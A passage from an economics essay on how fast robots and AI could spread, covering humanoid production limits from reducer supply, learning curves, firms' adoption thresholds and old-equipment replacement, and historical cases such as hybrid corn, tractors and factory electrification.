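These limits assume that nobody else buys the parts, so the practical limits are lower. But public data on some parts are poor, and actual production of those parts is probably higher than the estimates. The limit of 500,000 is about 31 times the 2025 output of humanoids, or five doublings. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in 2028.

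The limit also depends on the robot's design, above all on the hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the motorised units that move its joints) in each hand. If most of the industry built hands like that, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than today's suppliers mostly make. In October a Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware, along with custom gears that were not yet reliable enough. Fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate things and still survive constant wear.

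But robots may not need such hands to be useful. Much warehouse work and light manufacturing requires little dexterity, and better software can make up for crude hardware. The American company Physical Intelligence has used simple grippers for high-precision tasks.

Reducer makers can also expand much more easily than chip makers, because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Interesting Engineering reports that Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems still has 80 to 85% of strain wave reducer sales, but China's Leaderdrive has gone from nothing to about 10% in a few years. Leaderdrive is investing in capacity for another million reducers a year, enough for only about 83,000 humanoids at the 12 per robot implied by the limit in the table.

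Magnets also carry a political risk. Strong electric motors use neodymium magnets, and China has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for processing them. An export dispute could stop a Western robot factory even if the world made enough magnets.

### How many humanoids by 2030?

Denain and Rivière estimated humanoid production under both factory and component limits, in a scenario where robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. They judge production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then. Existing expansion plans should quadruple the supply of reducers over the same period, enough for about that many robots. Production of 5 to 10 million a year is plausible if reducer makers expand much faster and several waves of factories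 open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

These figures are below the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison. I find the lower range more convincing because it accounts for the year companies would lose to construction, though it relies on the same weak estimates of floor space and staffing. Production of machines that need fewer precision parts could grow faster. The central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year, and 100 to 200 million drones a year seems achievable without hitting hard limits.

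Market forecasts that don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do are several times lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts a little over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China, excluding robots that companies build for their own use, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Both figures are close to the present reducer limit, so meeting either forecast would require only modest growth in the supply of parts.

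The scenario assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. It leaves out superintelligent AI, which might plan the expansion better, and robots that help build more robots, which could shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production. It also assumes current designs, although someone might invent a useful robot that needs far fewer reducers.

Billions of people do physical work. Even 10 million new humanoids a year would add fewer than one for every hundred of them.

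### How costs fall with experience

As factories make more of something, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. The learning curve, also called Wright's law, describes this regularity:

c = c0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output (all the units ever made), c is the cost of one more unit, and Q0 and c0 are their starting values. The exponent b sets how fast cost falls as Q grows. If cost falls by a share r with each doubling of Q, then b = −log2(1 − r), so a fall of 20% gives b ≈ 0.32.

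In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd assumed that the cost of humanoid robots falls 20% with each doubling of production. He started from a cost of $100,000 per robot, when makers produced perhaps 10,000 a year. Ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $10,700 ($100,000 × 0.8^10). Todd chose 20% because it matches solar power and lies in the middle of a range of 5 to 40% across industries. At 5%, ten doublings would leave the cost at about $60,000, while at 40% they would bring it down to about $600.

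Todd counts a thousandfold rise in "production" as ten doublings, but the law concerns cumulative output, not yearly output. Suppose an industry has made a million machines and makes 100,000 a year. If it doubles its yearly output, it still needs five years to double its cumulative total and cut costs by 20%. If yearly output stays flat, costs still fall, but the next doubling takes ten years and the one after that takes twenty.

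While an industry is growing exponentially, its yearly and cumulative output double at about the same pace, so for now it matters little which one is used for humanoids. Manufacturers had made roughly 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, and ten doublings would bring the total to about 20 million. In Denain and Rivière's plausible case, the industry would reach that total in the early 2030s.

A bigger problem is that some of a robot's parts are already mass-produced. Manufacturers have made so many batteries and cameras that even millions of humanoids would add little to their production experience. If such parts made up half of the $100,000 cost and did not get cheaper, ten doublings of humanoid output would lower the total only to about $55,000.

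Prices have already fallen well below Todd's starting point of $100,000. Smart Analytics Global expects sales of about $1.6 billion from nearly 60,000 humanoids in 2026, or around $27,000 each. Cumulative output will have doubled only about twice since the end of 2025. At a 20% reduction per doubling, that would lower the price to about $64,000. Much of the remaining fall probably reflects a shift to small, cheap models for research and entertainment. Unitree's gross margin on humanoids and quadrupeds combined is 60%, so its production costs are about 40% of the sale price.

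### A billion robots from car plants?

Todd argues that production could reach about a billion robots a year, perhaps in less than five years, if companies converted the world's car plants. He bases this on weight. The industry makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. If robots weigh 80 kg and the plants turn out half as much weight in robots as they did in cars, the result is:

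135 billion kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd expects buyers for that many robots because they would be cheap to run. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles this, and electricity adds about $0.03. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to become negligible within six years, which would bring the total under $1 an hour. A robot contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thinks the purchase price could eventually fall to about $2,000, even allowing for the difficult parts.

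The three-year working life is a long way off. In October 2026 Musk listed making sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month among the problems Tesla still had to solve. A $10,000 robot that lasted a month of continuous work would cost about $14 an hour before maintenance, and human workers would be cheaper in much of the world.

Weight is also a poor measure of how many robots a car plant could make. An estimate based on floor space is about ten times smaller. If plants make 0.1 cars per square foot each year, the world's car plants cover about 900 million square feet. At 0.09 robots per square foot, they could make about 80 million humanoids a year. Tesla's plan for Fremont is more favourable to Todd's estimate, since it would make a million robots a year in space that used to make two low-volume car models, but Tesla has not yet shown that the line can make that many.

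Todd's billion humanoids a year would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, at 6 per robot, which is about 2,000 times current production. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, but that would still be less than a fiftieth of the number needed. Car plants can't fill the gap by converting their assembly lines, because making the gears requires new factories.

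A reader who replied to Todd's post made a broader version of this objection, arguing that the assembly plant is rarely what limits production. A large car factory depends on a whole region of suppliers, many of which make parts for other suppliers, and a shortage at any level can stop the line. Robots also need finer work than cars, and someone has to calibrate each robot's many joints before it leaves the factory. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years because people still built such machines by hand. That now looks too pessimistic for simpler humanoids, given AgiBot's 20,000. The point about suppliers has held up much better, as Tesla's trouble with hands and gears shows.

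Todd anticipated some of this. He wrote that a scarce component might be the bottleneck, and that production would probably take much longer to grow if companies couldn't use car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. Starting from about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, reaching a billion a year takes 14 doublings. At the current pace of one doubling every seven months, that would take a little over eight years, and the makers of reducers, sensors and screws would have to expand almost as fast for most of that time.

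## The buyer's decision: adoption costs and old equipment

A company that buys a robot also pays people to install it, program it for the parts it will handle and connect it to the rest of the production line. Office software needs similar work, such as linking it to the company's records and testing it on real cases. Integration cost is what a buyer spends beyond the purchase price to make a technology work in its operations, and it can rule out a purchase even when the product is cheap.

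### The adoption threshold

Take a firm that could use a technology at N places, each of them a worker's desk or a station on a production line. At each place it saves S dollars a year and pays a price P. It pays the integration cost I once. If it plans T years ahead, buying makes sense when the savings over those years exceed everything it spends:

N × S × T > N × P + I

Solving for N gives the adoption threshold, the scale above which buying pays:

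N > I / (S × T − P)

Suppose integration costs $200,000 and the firm looks three years ahead without discounting future savings. A program saves $10,000 per worker a year after its subscription fee, so P is zero and the savings per worker total $30,000 over the three years. The threshold is $200,000 / $30,000, or about 6.7, so the program saves more than it costs at firms with at least 7 workers who would use it.

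A robot that costs $150,000 per station and saves $60,000 a year would save $180,000 over three years, which is $30,000 more than its price. The threshold is again 7 stations. If the robot's price halves, the net saving rises to $105,000 per station and the threshold falls to 2. The program has no purchase price to halve, so its threshold for small firms can fall only if integration gets cheaper. Halving the integration cost would lower both thresholds to 4.

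The case for the robot is also much more sensitive to the assumptions. If it saves $50,000 a year instead of $60,000, the savings only just cover its price, and no firm is large enough to recover the integration cost. Discounting at 10% a year has the same effect, because three annual savings of $60,000 are then worth about $149,000 today, less than the robot costs. The same discounting raises the program's threshold only from 7 workers to 9. A longer horizon strengthens the case for the robot just as much, and an owner who looks five years ahead without discounting would buy it for 2 stations. Two sensible owners can therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them wants the money back sooner.

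The $200,000 in this example is a low estimate of the robot's full cost. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2019) found that Danish firms that imported industrial robots spent an average of $311,000 on the machinery. An industry rule of thumb is that machinery makes up about a third of the cost of a complete robot system, and installation and integration make up the rest. That puts the full cost near $1 million. At the same ratio, a $150,000 robot costs $450,000 installed, which takes seven and a half years to recover at savings of $60,000 a year.

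Halving the price of that robot would cut the total cost by only a sixth. For this buyer, eliminating the integration cost would save twice as much as getting the robot for free. As learning curves in robot factories bring prices down, buyers' total costs will therefore fall by a smaller percentage than robot prices, unless integration gets cheaper too.

### Why large firms buy first

If integration costs about the same for a plant with 5 stations as for one with 50, it may be worthwhile only for the larger plant. In Mileni Munari's economic model, a firm pays a fixed cost to automate each task and then produces every unit more cheaply. Larger firms automate more tasks because they save on more units. Anything that makes a firm grow, such as a jump in demand, also gives it more reason to automate.

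Danish firms that adopted robots tended to be larger than those that did not. Humlum linked customs records to data on every firm and worker in the country and identified 454 firms that had imported robots directly. In the year before they imported them, a typical one had about 58 employees, compared with 11 at a typical firm in the same industry. A 2018 survey, which also covered firms that bought through local suppliers, found that 31% of manufacturers used robots, almost thirty years after the machines arrived. These adopters were on average 2.61 times as large as other firms and made 54% of the industry's sales. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* also found that larger plants were more likely to adopt robots.

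Robots also make firms grow, so the causation could run the other way. To check this, Humlum paired each adopter with a firm that had similar sales and a similar wage bill in the years before adoption. The adopters' sales rose about 20% relative to those of the paired firms, far too little to explain a gap of 161%.

But size only partly explains which firms adopt. Humlum calculated that if every firm faced the same adoption cost, adopters would have been about six times as large as other firms, rather than the actual 2.61 times. Similar firms must therefore face very different costs, presumably because only some have a suitable building or an experienced engineer. He also estimated the average cost to adopters by working out what cost would explain why so many firms held back. It came to around 10% of a year's sales, slightly more than the $1 million estimate from machine prices. Some of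 the difference may be the cost of disruption, which machine prices don't include.

Paul David introduced the idea of an adoption threshold in 1966 to explain why American farmers were slow to buy mechanical reapers, arguing that most farms were too small. As Gross (2017) recounts in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Alan Olmstead replied in 1975 that farmers often owned reapers jointly or hired someone who had one. A contractor with twenty customers can pass a threshold that none of them could pass alone. Farmers can also expand to suit a machine. Nearly a third of the farms in a 1930 study took on more land after buying a tractor.

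### When a profitable purchase should wait

Suppose a machine costs $150,000 and saves a firm $25,000 a year, and the firm will need it for the next ten years. Buying it today earns the firm $100,000 over the decade. If the same machine will be 20% cheaper next year, waiting until then costs the firm $25,000 in savings but takes $30,000 off the price, so the firm comes out $5,000 ahead.

A year later the price is $120,000. If it's about to fall by another 20%, waiting another year would lower the price by $24,000, which is less than the machine would save in that year, so the firm should buy. Leaving interest aside, a firm should wait as long as the expected fall in price is more than the machine would save in the meantime.

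Economists often put the same point in terms of rent. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, treat the cost of owning a machine for a year as what a competitive rental company would charge. With today's price p0, next year's price p1, an interest rate r and a share δ lost to wear, a simple version is:

rent = p0 − (1 − δ) × p1 / (1 + r)

At 5% interest and with no wear, a $150,000 machine rents for about $7,100 a year if its price stays the same. If its price is going to fall by 20% over the year, the rent is about $35,700. The machine does the same work in both cases, but in the second the rental company has to charge more to cover the machine's loss in value.

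Firms seem to look ahead in this way, and Humlum's model of Danish manufacturers assumes they do. When he simulated a temporary tax on robots, many firms delayed buying until the tax was due to expire, so it reduced adoption more than a permanent tax of similar size.

The price falls only if some firms buy early, because robot makers cut their costs by producing more. The early buyers are the firms with the most to gain. A firm that saves $60,000 a year would lose $30,000 by waiting for the 20% price cut, so it buys now. Its order helps bring the price down for the firm that saves $25,000.

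Hardly anyone should buy a machine whose price is falling as fast as the cost of AI. Customers who pay for AI by the month or by the token mostly avoid this problem, because they get next year's lower prices even if they start today. Waiting therefore saves them little on the service itself, but they may still benefit from postponing the integration work if they expect the next model to need much less of it.

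### Salter's rule for old machines

A firm that already owns a machine faces a different comparison, which the economist Wilfred Salter worked out in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) to explain why modern and outdated equipment run side by side in the same industry. As Harcourt explains in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*, an old machine only has to earn its running costs, while a new one has to earn its full cost, including its purchase price and a normal profit. The owner has already paid for the old machine and can't get that money back by scrapping it.

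An owner should keep an old machine as long as its running cost is below the full cost of a new one. Suppose the old machine costs $70,000 a year to run, $60,000 of it in wages. An automated replacement costs only $20,000 a year to run, $10,000 of it in wages, but recovering its purchase price and earning a normal profit adds $60,000 a year. Its full cost is therefore $80,000 a year, so the owner keeps the old machine even though the new one is $50,000 a year cheaper to run.

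A new company with no equipment makes the opposite choice, and both companies are right. The new company would have to buy even the old design, and if that adds $20,000 a year to the $70,000, the automated machine is cheaper by $10,000 a year.

Higher wages or competition can make the old machine uneconomic before it wears out. If wages rise by a quarter, its running cost rises to $85,000 a year while the full cost of the new one rises only to $82,500, so the owner should replace it. As competing firms install more of the new machines, total output grows and the price of the product falls towards the new machines' full cost. At that price, a machine that costs $70,000 a year to run is still worth running, but one that costs $85,000 loses money.

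Some machines last a very long time under these conditions. *In Praise of Old-School Technology*, a column in the trade magazine *Gear Technology*, reported that its writer saw more 50-year-old hobbers (machines that cut gear teeth) and 20-year-old grinders in American shops than anything else. The newest grinders could do things people had only dreamed of twenty years earlier, the column added, but most firms couldn't afford to buy the latest machines very often. This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it is plausible for equipment that still cuts good gears and that its owners paid for decades ago.

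Under Salter's rule, old machines are much harder to replace than manual work. Wages are a running cost, and an employer who stops paying them loses only what it spent on hiring, training and severance. A robot that replaces people therefore has to cost less than the whole of the old method, while one that replaces older machines has to cost less than their running costs alone, which may be small. A warehouse that installed conveyors and sorting machines a few years ago could be less likely to buy humanoids than one where people still push trolleys.

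### How long the old stock lasts

When owners keep machines until they wear out, the age of the existing stock limits how fast a new kind can take over. If machines last 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 6.7% of them wear out each year. Even if every machine sold from today is automated, half the stock will still be the old kind after 7.5 years, and a tenth after 13.5 years.

In practice, automated machines never take all the sales at once. If machines last 15 years and the automated share of sales climbs steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, the machines sold in that decade make up two thirds of the stock, and half of them are automated. So at the end of the decade every new machine is automated, but only a third of the machines in use are. The last non-automated machines will keep running for another 15 years.

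A growing industry switches to new machines faster because it buys them to expand as well as to replace old ones. If the stock grows 5% a year, old machines make up about 35% of it after 7.5 years, compared with 50% without growth. Owners can also scrap machines early under Salter's rule. But replacing the whole stock in 5 years instead of 15 means building machines at three times the normal replacement rate, and most of the extra factories needed to build them would be largely idle afterwards.

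Software updates avoid all of this, because the new version runs on the same device and nobody has to wait for the old version to wear out. The same is true of a robot's software, unless a new skill needs a better hand or camera. In that case, how fast the skill spreads depends on how quickly owners replace their hardware.

Past technologies also seem to have spread faster where buyers had no old stock to use up. Manuelli and Seshadri collected estimates of how long technologies took to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, depending on the region, while diesel locomotives took 25 years and steam locomotives 54. Farmers buy seed every spring, but a railway buys a locomotive to last for decades. Locomotives also cost far more than seed, so durability probably explains only part of the difference.

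Counting the equipment in use can make buyers look slower to adopt new technology than they were. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, but a farmer still using a horse in 1935 may simply have bought it years before. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, analysed the switch from horses to tractors as a problem of replacing capital and found that farmers had switched much faster than historians generally thought.

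### Hybrid corn: how far profit explains speed

Seed is the simplest case for testing whether buyers respond to profit, because a farmer can try it without a large investment. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the adoption of hybrid corn, each with a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he argued that profit explained much of the variation in all three. Seed companies' expected profits influenced the starting date, and farmers' profits influenced the speed and the ceiling.

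Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels depended on how much the land already produced. At 20%, a field that gave 50 bushels an acre gained 10, while one that gave 20 gained 4. Farmers switched fastest where yields were highest. Much of the remaining variation in how fast they switched tracked the acres of corn per farm. The adoption threshold would predict this if learning about a new seed takes about the same effort on a large farm as on a small one.

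Differences in profitability also help explain where adoption levelled off. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where they were profitable only on better or irrigated land. Even in Iowa, almost all farmers first tried hybrids on only part of their land, which cost little if the seed failed, whereas a firm can't test a robot line by installing a third of it.

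Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes this account of early adoption. He points out that Griliches's sources for the yield advantage dated from 1940 or later, several years after the first farmers switched. Sutch used Iowa field trials from 1926 to 1940 that compared hybrid and ordinary seed in adjacent fields. Hybrids yielded at least 1% more in all but two of 166 comparisons. Yet he argues that as late as 1936 they had no clear economic advantage. Farmers could save ordinary seed from their own harvest, but they had to buy hybrid seed every year.

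On his account, the early adopters responded to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. The department's head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then persuaded many others, because one hybrid survived them visibly better.

Sutch's objection matters most for the first few years, when hybrids covered very little land (about 0.1% of the country's corn acreage in 1933). Most of the switch came after 1936, with better hybrids, and Griliches's comparison of regions holds up fairly well for that period, but it can't fully separate profit from other causes. Griliches conceded that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, so low income or little schooling could explain some of what he attributed to low yields. He later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with his curve, in which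 adoption rises simply because time passes, and that in his thesis he had tried a version in which adoption depended directly on profitability.

### Tractors: wages, quality and the wrong crops

Farmers clearly seemed too slow to buy tractors. Tractor prices fell steeply between 1910 and 1920 and were not much lower in the 1940s, so farmers apparently had as much reason to buy in the 1920s as later. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that in 1929 a tractor was profitable on Corn Belt farms of more than 100 acres, yet only about half of those farms had one. She blamed a lack of credit.

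Manuelli and Seshadri argue that no barriers slowed farmers' adoption of tractors. In their model, farmers know everything they need to, can rent any machine or animal, and choose the cheapest way to farm each year. Using actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model predicted a number of tractors that closely matched the real one over time, including its S-shaped growth.

Wages are an important part of Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation. Farming with horses took more labour than farming with tractors, so a tractor saved more money when wages were high. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half over the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, their model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Tractor quality also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 by the study's index,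 and without that improvement the model predicted far too few tractors.

Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The real test is how well the model matches the path between those years. It does show that a slow S-curve is not in itself evidence of ignorance, poor credit or stubbornness.

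Gross helps explain why some farmers bought tractors decades before others, which a national model can't do. Early tractors suited some crops much better than others. According to a 1922 study, they could do 77% of the field work for grains such as wheat, but only 38% for crops planted in rows, such as corn, because they sat too low and crushed the plants. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the rest of the work, while five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor. The tractor replaced one or two horses at most, so cutting its price would hardly have increased adoption on corn farms.

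In 1925 International Harvester brought out the Farmall, a tractor that had high clearance and adjustable wheels and could work in both kinds of field. Executives had voted to stop funding the project in 1921, but the company's president kept it going with special funds. Other makers copied the design within a few years.

Gross compared Midwestern counties before and after the change. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor use rose 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of farmland in wheat, and the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. He calculates that if early tractors had spread as fast in corn regions as in wheat regions, the Midwest would have had about 26% more of them in 1930. Credit can't easily explain this sequence, because the Dakotas were among the first to adopt tractors despite a collapse in wheat prices and a wave of farm foreclosures.

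Wages and versatility both enter the adoption threshold through S, the yearly saving. The corn farmers' problem is common in automation. A machine that does 38% of a job may save much less than 38% of the job's cost if the buyer has to keep the old horses, or the old staff, for everything else. Olmstead's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* describes a long period in which farms used horses and tractors together, and attributes it largely to the limits of early tractors.

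### Computer vision in 2024, and AI costs since

The best-known attempt to apply an adoption threshold to AI is *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, January 2024). It was meant to improve on studies of "exposure", which count the jobs AI might be able to do, whether or not anyone would pay for it. The paper covers computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, in tasks such as checking products for defects. The Decoder reported that about 36% of American jobs outside farming included at least one such task, but only 8% included one that an employer would find worth automating.

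The tasks that computer vision could do accounted for 1.6% of pay in the economy, according to The Decoder. Only 23% of that work, measured by pay, was worth automating because of the large upfront costs, Fortune (2024) reported. That comes to about 0.4% of pay in the economy. Writing for Brookings, the researchers called this a "last mile" problem because existing technology could handle 80% of the vision tasks, but adapting it to each business made most of them too expensive to automate. Even if costs fell 20% a year, they expected computer vision to take decades to become worthwhile across these tasks, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. They expected faster progress if costs fell more quickly or if suppliers sold the systems as a shared service.

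Some AI costs have since fallen much faster than that. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling 13-fold a year, while ten years of 20% reductions make something about nine times cheaper. But the last mile is mostly other work, such as collecting examples and connecting the system to the production line.

In the earlier software example, suppose $50,000 of the $200,000 integration cost is computing and $150,000 is people's work. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to $150,500 and the threshold falls from 7 workers to 6. If a general model needs so little adapting that integration costs $20,000, the threshold falls to 1.

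*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, notes that firms increasingly start from a general model that already performs a task to some standard. That standard is good enough for some tasks, but for many others the firm still has to pay for its own data and further training, and the last improvements are the most expensive. Suppose that each tenfold increase in data halves the error rate. Cutting errors from 10% to 5% then takes ten times the original amount of data, and cutting them from 10% to 1% takes about 2,100 times the original amount.

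Many firms should therefore stop short of full automation and keep people for the cases the system gets wrong. Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations, asking 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate each task has to be. They found that firms acting alone would profit from automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and that most of the savings would come from partial automation. Their study measures something different from the earlier one, because it lets firms choose how accurate a system to buy, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that AI became less useful.

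The 11% could still be too high for small firms. Li and colleagues count the working time that AI saves as a saving in labour costs, but a workshop with only one inspector still has to pay a full wage when AI does part of the job. Unless the workshop has other work for the inspector, it pays for the AI without reducing its wage bill, much like the corn farmer who bought a tractor and still had to feed the horses.

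For businesses in general, though, the share worth automating is probably well above 11% when they can share a system, because that estimate assumes each firm pays for its own development. Li and colleagues find that the share rises sharply if one supplier develops a system and sells it to every firm with the same task. A development cost of $200,000 spread over a thousand customers is $200 each, and each customer then pays to connect the system to its own operations.

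## Reorganising work around a new technology

A purchase that clears the adoption threshold can still deliver less than the buyer expected. The buyer has paid the integration cost of getting the new technology to run, but the work around it is often still organised to suit the old one. Reorganising that work takes complementary investment, or spending on new processes, skills, data and organisation. Managers can take years to work out what to change, and much of the benefit may not come until they have.

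Paul David made this argument about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists couldn't explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He wrote that electricity had also looked disappointing when it was about as old as the microprocessor was in 1990. Around 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work.

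### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most American factories of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how it turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor below the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, or up through holes to the next floor. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

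Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Early adopters put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill got its power from a dam upriver but still made cloth the same way as before.

Some manufacturers had meanwhile begun to split up the shafts. By 1892 General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, each turning a fairly short shaft that drove a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, let one department work late without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Architects could also add wings to a factory, because the shafts in each wing no longer had to connect to a central engine.

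The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. A few firms tried it before 1900, but it became the usual method only in the 1920s. Factories could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less distance between steps. With no shafts overhead, cranes could lift heavy parts anywhere in the plant and more light reached the floor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that manufacturers could put the whole process on a single storey, in a lighter building whose walls didn't have to support the shafts.

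Energy savings alone would hardly have justified all this. Fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, so it saved at most about 0.75% of costs. But F. B. Crocker, a professor who collected manufacturers' reports on electric drive, found in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The average gain was probably smaller, because his examples came from manufacturers who chose to share their results, but even a small part of that increase would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

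The shares below come from the horsepower figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). Steam turbines and internal combustion engines supplied the rest.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Water power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
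| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |
| 1939 | 86% | 8% | 1% |

The table overstates how much of the work electricity had taken over by the 1920s. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor had to cover only the group's average load plus a margin. Part of the rise after 1919 therefore came from installing more horsepower per machine.

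Steam engines that drove machinery directly had a capacity of 12.0 million horsepower in 1909 and 11.5 million in 1919. Owners kept most of their steam engines over that decade, so electricity became the main source of power almost entirely by supplying the growth in capacity. Steam capacity then fell by 40% in the 1920s.

This fits Salter's rule for old machines. David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the cost of replacing plants that still worked well, and argue that firms could build fully electric plants in large numbers only when investment conditions improved in the 1920s. The change was also slow because power companies did not offer factories much cheaper electricity until about 1914 to 1917, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take motors. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. A shoe factory in Maine was still using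 electrically driven line shafts in 1962.

Productivity rose sharply once unit drive became common. For about thirty years, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause must have affected most of manufacturing. Industries that electrified more also got more output from each unit of capital.

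The labour market also changed as factories electrified. Hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices after 1920 than a decade earlier, as the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the productivity surge came from electricity.

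### The productivity J-curve

A firm that is reorganising can look less productive than it is. Its staff draw wages while they redesign processes and learn new skills. Statisticians count those wages as a cost but mostly don't count the new processes and skills as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out the consequences in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in total. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work on new processes instead. Measured output drops to $9 million a year, or 10% less per worker. If the new processes are worth the $1 million a year they cost, the firm's true output has not fallen. In the third year, all 100 workers make goods again, and the new processes let them produce $11.5 million, 15% more than at the start. Measured output per worker therefore rises by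 28% from the second year to the third.

The real improvement is smaller than that jump. Much of the jump is recovery from the dip, and some of the rest is a return on the $2 million the firm put into its processes. If an investment like this has to earn 15% a year to cover profit and obsolescence, that return accounts for $300,000 of the extra $1.5 million. The true gain over the starting point is then $1.2 million, or 12%.

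For a whole economy, the relation is roughly:

measured productivity growth ≈ true growth − i × gI + u × gU

Here i is uncounted investment as a share of counted output, and gI is its growth rate. The accumulated stock of processes and skills grows at rate gU, and u is its earnings as a share of counted output. In the early years, investment grows fast and the stock is too small to earn much, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps growing, and measured growth is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

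Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to computer hardware and software in the United States. They estimated the uncounted investment from share prices, since investors value firms that use a lot of software at much more than the cost of their counted assets. The difference presumably reflects good processes and skilled staff. After this adjustment, total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official measure by 2017, a figure that Barr (2026) cites in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*. So even after decades of computer use, the uncounted investment had lowered official productivity by more than its returns had raised it.

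The 15.9% estimate depends on how much of a firm's extra value comes from its processes and skills. Investors also pay more for a firm that faces little competition, and sometimes they are too optimistic. If either explains much of the extra value, the true gap is smaller. The estimate also covers computing in general, and in 2017 few firms used AI enough to affect the total much.

### Early results from firms that use AI

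The best evidence of a dip in productivity after adopting AI comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average at firms that adopted AI. Adopters differ from other firms in ways that could hide some of the loss, and correcting for this raised the estimated short-run loss to as much as 60 percentage points. Few factories could survive a loss that large for long, so the corrected figure is better evidence that productivity fell than of how far it fell.

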